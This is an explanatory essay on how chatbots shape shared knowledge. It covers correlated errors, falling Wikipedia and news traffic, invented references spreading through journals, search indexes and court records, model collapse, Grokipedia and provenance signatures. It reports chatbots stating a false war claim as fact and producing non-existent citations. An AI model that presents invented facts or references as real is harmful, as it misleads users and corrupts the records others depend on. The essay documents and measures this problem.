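Chatbots could also lead people to agree on something false. During the same war, a false claim spread that flight data showed China sending military aid to Iran by cargo plane. Six days after the claim appeared online, NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, asked 11 leading chatbots about it, and six repeated it as fact. The Grok and Perplexity accounts on X also told users it was true. Asking a second chatbot could therefore have made a user more confident in the false claim.

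The convergence argument is hard to apply to breaking news, because experts haven't yet formed opinions for models to lean towards. Older subjects carry a different risk. The Argument observes that ChatGPT's errors tend towards mainstream opinion rather than the fringe. Such errors are usually less harmful than a conspiracy theory but harder to spot, because they resemble what informed people already believe. Williams acknowledges that experts are sometimes wrong and that losing diversity of opinion could be dangerous.

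A simple calculation shows what diversity contributes. Take 100 facts and an assistant that is wrong about two of them. If everyone in the country uses it, they agree on all 100 facts and are all wrong about the same two. Now divide the population equally among ten assistants, each wrong 2% of the time, with unrelated errors. The average person still holds two false beliefs. But the chance that at least one assistant is wrong about a given fact is

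$$1 - 0.98^{10} \approx 0.18,$$

so people disagree about roughly 18 of the 100 facts, and on nearly all of those a large majority is right. The country with ten assistants has a smaller baseline but many more opportunities to notice an error. Real models fall somewhere in between, because their errors overlap.

People can benefit from these disagreements only if they find out about them, which is less likely when the answers are private. *Who Checks the Fact Checkers*, a philosophy paper, argues that a complex network of human intermediaries who openly challenge one another may regulate information better than AI, and that relying on AI could damage this network. The archivist with the 1922 ballots would need such intermediaries, because telling the assistant about the ballots might change its answer in that one conversation, but the rest of the country would still be planning to celebrate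 a year early.

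## What happens to the sources the answers depend on

The archivist can show that the election took place in 1922 because somebody kept the ballot papers. Chatbots also depend on records that other people keep. Models learn from encyclopedias, newspapers, court reports and journals, and chatbots with a search tool look things up in them. Heavy use of chatbots could damage these records by drawing away readers and income, which would leave fewer people to maintain them, and by letting false generated text get into them.

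### Wikipedia's readers and editors

From March to August 2025, people viewed 8% fewer Wikipedia pages than in the same months of 2024, according to Computing's *Wikipedia reports traffic drop, blames AI search and social media* (2025). Human views are difficult to count because some bots imitate people. For example, a surge of traffic from Brazil in May 2025 turned out to come from bots. Pew Research Center reports that bots viewed Wikipedia more than 88 billion times in 2025. People viewed it about 185 billion times a year on average over the past decade.

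The Signpost (2026), a newspaper by Wikipedia's volunteers, cites a larger fall. The analytics company Similarweb estimates that Wikipedia lost 23% of its visits, or 1.1 billion a month, between 2022 and 2025. Both figures could be right, because the 8% covers one year and counts page views instead of visits. The cause is less clear. 404 Media's *Wikipedia Says AI Is Causing a Dangerous Decline in Human Visitors* reports that the Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit that hosts the site, points to chatbots and search summaries. The Signpost's writer doubts that AI summaries explain most of the fall and suspects a generational change.

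The Foundation worries that fewer visitors will mean fewer volunteers and donors. There is some evidence on volunteers. In *Wikipedia Contributions in the Wake of ChatGPT* (2025), Lyu, Siderius and colleagues found that new, popular articles resembling what ChatGPT could write lost more views and edits after its launch than those that didn't. Similarly, Del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs (2024) estimated that ChatGPT reduced activity on Stack Overflow, a public question-and-answer site for programmers, by about a quarter within six months.

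Mistakes could last longer in an article that loses readers. Suppose an article with a wrong birthday gets 100 views a day, and one reader in 5,000 corrects it. The mistake then lasts 50 days on average. With 8% fewer views it lasts 54 days, and with 23% fewer it lasts 65. Chatbots may also repeat the wrong date to people who never see the article and so have no chance to correct it.

### Search traffic to news publishers

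The measured fall for news sites is steeper. Visits from Google search to more than 2,500 of them fell by about a third in the year to November 2025, according to Chartbeat, which measures traffic for publishers. Some of this would probably have happened anyway, since the comparison starts in the month of an American presidential election. But the fall fits the browsing data from March 2025, in which people clicked on ordinary search results about half as often when Google showed an AI summary.

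The 43% figure that also circulates is a forecast. News executives surveyed for the Reuters Institute's 2026 report on industry trends expected search traffic to fall by that much, on average, over the next three years. That works out to about 17% a year, so they expected the decline to slow. If traffic kept falling by a third every year, publishers would lose 70% of it in three years.

AI companies can pay for the sources they use, and some do. OpenAI has a licensing deal with News Corp, and Amazon has one with the New York Times. The Wikimedia Foundation sells fast, large-scale access to its articles, and in January 2026 it named Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and Perplexity as customers. These payments can keep servers running and reporters employed. They help small publishers less, because small publishers have little to bargain with. Yet a local newspaper may be the only source for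 a fact such as a village councillor's birthday. In the Reuters Institute survey, only about a fifth of executives expected substantial income from licensing. Wikipedia's editors are volunteers, so money can't directly replace those who leave.

Another reply is that page views are a poor measure of a source's health. If a chatbot gives someone the right birthday from Wikipedia, the article has served its purpose without a visit. This seems right for an encyclopedia without advertisements, as long as enough editors remain, but less convincing for a newspaper that pays its reporters out of advertising and subscriptions. The traffic figures don't show that Wikipedia has become less accurate. For both kinds of source, better measures would be how many people are adding and correcting facts, and how long errors last.

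### The path of an invented reference

In September 2025 the American journal PNAS published a commentary on the ageing brain by two Israeli researchers. They had asked Microsoft's Copilot to turn a list of PubMed numbers, which identify medical papers, into formatted references, and hadn't checked its output. 李 and 梅 (2026), in *谁的锅？* (roughly, "Whose fault is it?"), report that most of the dozen or so references in the commentary could not be found in public databases. The task needed only a lookup, since searching PubMed by number returns either the right paper or nothing.

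From there, an invented reference can travel further:

1. A chatbot writes it, and an author pastes it into a paper.
2. A journal publishes the paper. Reviewers rarely look up every reference.
3. A search index lists it. Information Matters explains that Google Scholar collects the references inside papers as well as the papers themselves, so a work that doesn't exist can still get an entry.
4. Another author searches for the title, finds the entry and cites the work too. Tay (2025), in *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025*, describes a non-existent paper with 43 citations in Google Scholar.
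5. A chatbot finds the entry in a search, or a new model learns the reference from the papers that cite it, and gives it to somebody else.

Only the first two steps are documented for the PNAS references, and PNAS retracted the commentary in July 2026. The third and fourth steps are known from other references. The fifth is easy to predict but harder to observe, because few people see another person's answers. Tay also points out that non-existent references circulated before language models, so a careless human can start the same chain.

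A citation index sometimes alerts the supposed author of a hallucinated reference. In *The Growing Problem of Hallucinated Citations*, Naddaf and Quill describe how Google Scholar notified the computer scientist Guillaume Cabanac that a dental journal had cited him. He didn't recognise the reference, whose title resembled that of a preprint he had posted in 2021.

In court, the first stages can happen much faster. A British prosecutor cited a non-existent case to the High Court in 2026. The Guardian, quoted in guestposter's *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (2026), understood that the case came from an AI answer during an internet search. Judgments can then carry such inventions into the permanent record. Charlotin's database of such cases includes a Tennessee decision whose editors kept the non-existent citations because they were part of the official text, but removed the links and added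 a note at the top. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) describes similar warnings in the main legal research services. Like the marginal note in a birth register, these warnings alert readers to errors without changing the record.

### Counting the inventions in court

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps a database made up mainly of decisions in which a court found or implied that somebody had relied on invented material. It held 912 cases in November 2025. A year later it held 2,334, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026).

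The number of new cases has been falling, though. Charlotin recorded 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the fourth by 23 November. At that rate the fourth quarter would end with about 200, although cases found later will probably raise the figure. He credits better models and tools for most of the decline, and doesn't consider the total large. The database can't include inventions that no judge noticed, and some judges may no longer bother to mention the ones they notice.

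A Stanford study from November 2026 measured how many court filings people write with AI help, which is a different question. Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses* reports that the share of civil complaints in Santa Clara County, California, with signs of AI drafting rose from almost none in 2022 to more than a third in 2026. Among people without lawyers, the share rose from 19% in 2024 to 72% in 2026, according to Focal News' *Stanford Study Finds AI Use in Bay Area Civil Lawsuits Surged* (2026).

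These estimates depend heavily on method. One detector flagged between 10% and 98% of the same complaints, depending on its settings. The researchers therefore calibrated their tools on nearly 1,000 filings in which judges had found fake citations, which AI had almost certainly helped write. They then estimated how many new filings were more like these than like filings from before ChatGPT.

If AI drafting is rising while recorded fabrications fall, an AI-drafted filing is probably less likely to contain one than before. The comparison is loose, because the Stanford study covers four state courts and Charlotin's database covers dozens of countries. Daniel Ho, one of the Stanford researchers, also worries about unreliable arguments that cite only real cases. A search for fake cases wouldn't find those arguments.

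### Counting the inventions in science

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers. They searched for each title in large bibliographic databases and finally in Google Scholar. Some real works fail such a search because of odd formatting or obscure sources, so the researchers used the failure rate before ChatGPT as a baseline and counted only the excess. By August 2025 the excess was 0.39% of references on arXiv, a site for preprints in physics, mathematics and computing, and 1.91% on SSRN, which covers the social sciences and law. They estimated 146,932 invented references for 2025 across four collections, assuming the trend continued to the end of the year.

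Most affected papers contained only a few invented references among real ones. About 79% of the invented references submitted to arXiv got past its moderators. Zhao and colleagues checked the published versions of 2,241 biology preprints that had untraceable references, and 85.3% of the invented references were still there.

In May 2026, the Lancet published a separate audit of about 2.5 million biomedical papers, led by Maxim Topaz of Columbia University. Topaz told 林 (2026), in *AI催生生物医学科研危机？* ("Is AI causing a crisis in biomedical research?"), that the rate was about 4 invented references per 10,000 papers in 2023 and 56.9 in early 2026. He began the work after a chatbot put a false reference in his own article. He had checked the references but missed the false one, which a journal editor then questioned.

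Both audits cover PubMed Central, a free archive of biomedical papers, but their estimates differ widely. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 0.27% of references in its August 2025 papers were invented. At about 51 references per paper, that is roughly 1,400 invented references per 10,000 papers, about 25 times Topaz's later figure. Topaz's team tried to separate fabrications from typing errors and shortened titles, and had people review the results, so it probably missed many fabrications. Zhao's excess of untraceable titles can include references that weren't invented, such as a growing number to obscure reports. The true rate is probably between the two estimates. In both audits, the steep rise begins in mid-2024.

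At the time of Topaz's audit, journals had neither corrected nor retracted 98.4% of the affected papers. He also found more fabrications in review articles (16.7 per 10,000) than in other papers (10.6), which matters because doctors' guidelines draw on reviews.

Smaller counts point the same way:

- Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, found nearly 300 affected papers at three language-technology conferences in 2024 and 2025, most of them from 2025.
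- *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) reports 3 invented references in the 2025 proceedings of the main American conference on computing education and 17 in the 2026 proceedings.
- Cursor's *Growing number of phantom citations in scientific articles* (2026) reports a sevenfold rise since ChatGPT in the share of Dutch articles with such references.

Invented references are easy to count in science because a reference either matches a publication or doesn't. Quotations are harder to look up. A 2026 book about AI and truth contained invented quotations. Techdirt lists five nonexistent people whom a site called News-USA Today quoted within two months as experts from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital rights group.

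### Training on generated text

Model collapse is the deterioration of models that learn from the output of earlier models. In its simplest form, it comes from chance. Suppose each new model trains only on text that the previous model generated, and each model repeats a fact as often, on average, as it appeared in its own training text. A birthday that appeared once will appear once on average in the next text, but it has about a 37% chance of not appearing at all. Once it is missing, later models can't learn it. If $q_n$ is the chance that a fact with one mention has disappeared after $n$ generations, then

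$$q_0 = 0, \qquad q_{n+1} = e^{\,q_n - 1}.$$

A fact with $k$ mentions disappears only if all $k$ die out, which has probability $q_n^k$.

| Mentions in the original text | Lost after 1 generation | Lost after 10 generations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 84% |
| 10 | less than 0.01% | 18% |
| 100 | practically 0% | practically 0% |

A head of state's birthday would survive this process, and most of the birthdays that appeared once would not.

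Shumailov and colleagues made famous the idea that models get worse when trained on model-generated text in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024). They trained a small model on Wikipedia text, then trained each new version on the previous version's output. By the ninth generation, the model responded to a prompt about medieval church towers with a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. When they kept 10% of the original text in each round, the model got only slightly worse.

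Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues replied in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) that nobody deletes the old web whenever a new model comes out. They compared replacing the old data in each generation with adding generated data to it. In a simple statistical model where the first generation has error $E$, the error after $n$ generations is

$$nE \ \text{ with replacement,} \qquad \text{and at most } E\left(1+\tfrac14+\tfrac19+\dots+\tfrac1{n^2}\right) \text{ with accumulation.}$$

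After ten generations, the error is $10E$ if each generation's text replaces the earlier text, and at most $1.55E$ if the text accumulates. With accumulation, the error never exceeds about $1.65E$, however many generations follow. Accumulation also keeps the single mention of a birthday in the training text.

Later results are less reassuring than this, but much less severe than the jackrabbit example. In *Strong Model Collapse* (2024), Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues showed that even 1% of poor generated data can limit how much a model gains from more training text. They call this collapse too, although the model need not get worse. Schaeffer and colleagues complained in 2025 that researchers were using eight different definitions of the term. Models have become much more accurate since 2024, even as generated text has spread across the web. Developers choose their training text, and they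 deliberately use generated text where they can check it, as in mathematics.

Collapse is therefore unlikely for leading models. But keeping the original text doesn't remove new false text. If one old page gives the right birthday and nine generated pages wrongly give 3 July, a model that has learned from all ten will probably answer 3 July, and its prose will be as good as ever.

### An encyclopedia by people and one by a model

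The English Wikipedia has rules against this. Since August 2025, administrators can delete an article without the usual discussion if it shows clear signs of unreviewed model output, such as references that don't exist. In 2026 editors prohibited using language models to write or rewrite articles, with exceptions for light copy-editing and translation. The Stanford detector's range of 10% to 98% suggests that the ban is difficult to enforce when the text is fluent and plausible. Non-existent references are better evidence, because any editor can check whether a reference exists.

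In October 2025, xAI launched Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by a language model. It opened with about 885,000 articles, many of them closely based on Wikipedia's.

| | Wikipedia | Grokipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes an entry | Volunteers | Grok |
| Who can correct it | Almost anyone, directly | Readers suggest a change and Grok decides |
| Who settles a dispute | Other editors, in public | Grok |
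| What trace remains | Every version, with the account and time of each edit | The time of Grok's last check and a log of suggestions |

Grokipedia has some advantages over Wikipedia, since a model can revise thousands of articles in a day and volunteers can be slow, biased or wrong. But if Grok has learned a wrong birthday and gives it every time, it may reject a correction for the same reason it made the mistake. On Wikipedia, the person who reviews an edit usually isn't the one who made the error. Readers can also find the edit that changed a date and ask the editor why.

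Grokipedia's errors can spread to other companies' chatbots. In January 2026 the Guardian found that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had cited Grokipedia nine times in answers to just over a dozen questions. Because Grok writes Grokipedia, a user who compared ChatGPT's answer with Grok's might not have been comparing independent sources.

### Archives, signatures and stable versions

Archives such as the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine keep dated copies of web pages. A copy from before late 2022 can't contain text from ChatGPT. If a birthday appears in it, the date didn't start as a chatbot's guess, though a person may still have got it wrong. Archives also preserve the original text that prevents model collapse. But newer facts, such as the birthday of somebody born in 2024, have no page from before ChatGPT to check against.

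Signed provenance would help with new pages. A publisher's software computes a checksum of a file and signs the checksum with a secret key. Anyone can use the matching public key to confirm that the file came from that publisher and hasn't been altered. C2PA is an industry standard for attaching such signatures to photographs, videos and documents. Loth and colleagues surveyed 21 experts, who preferred provenance standards to software that tries to detect generated content. The experts rated detection software lowest of five remedies, at about 3.4 out of 7 for effectiveness.

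A digital signature proves who signed a file and that the file hasn't changed since, but a publisher can still sign a file that gives a false birthday. The signature doesn't cover what a chatbot says about the file, so users still have to check the source, and few do.

Every past version of a Wikipedia article has its own permanent address. If a chatbot cited the exact version it had used, a reader could tell whether the chatbot had misreported the article or an editor had since changed it. A researcher could also use these addresses to trace a false date to the edit that introduced it.

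The equivalent protection for references is a register that lists only works someone has actually published. Zhao and colleagues accepted a title as real if Google Scholar showed several papers citing it, so a made-up title that enough authors had copied would pass their test. Crossref, where publishers register their own articles, is harder to contaminate this way. In law, *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes the Free Law Project's free tools for checking citations against court records. Tay describes academic search tools that use a curated index from the start, copying each reference from it so that the model never writes one.

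Efforts to protect publishers' income can weaken the archives. In early 2026 the Guardian and the New York Times were restricting the Internet Archive's access to their articles because they feared that AI companies would use the archive to take their work without paying. If either newspaper later changes a date in an article without noting the change, there may be no independent copy of the original.
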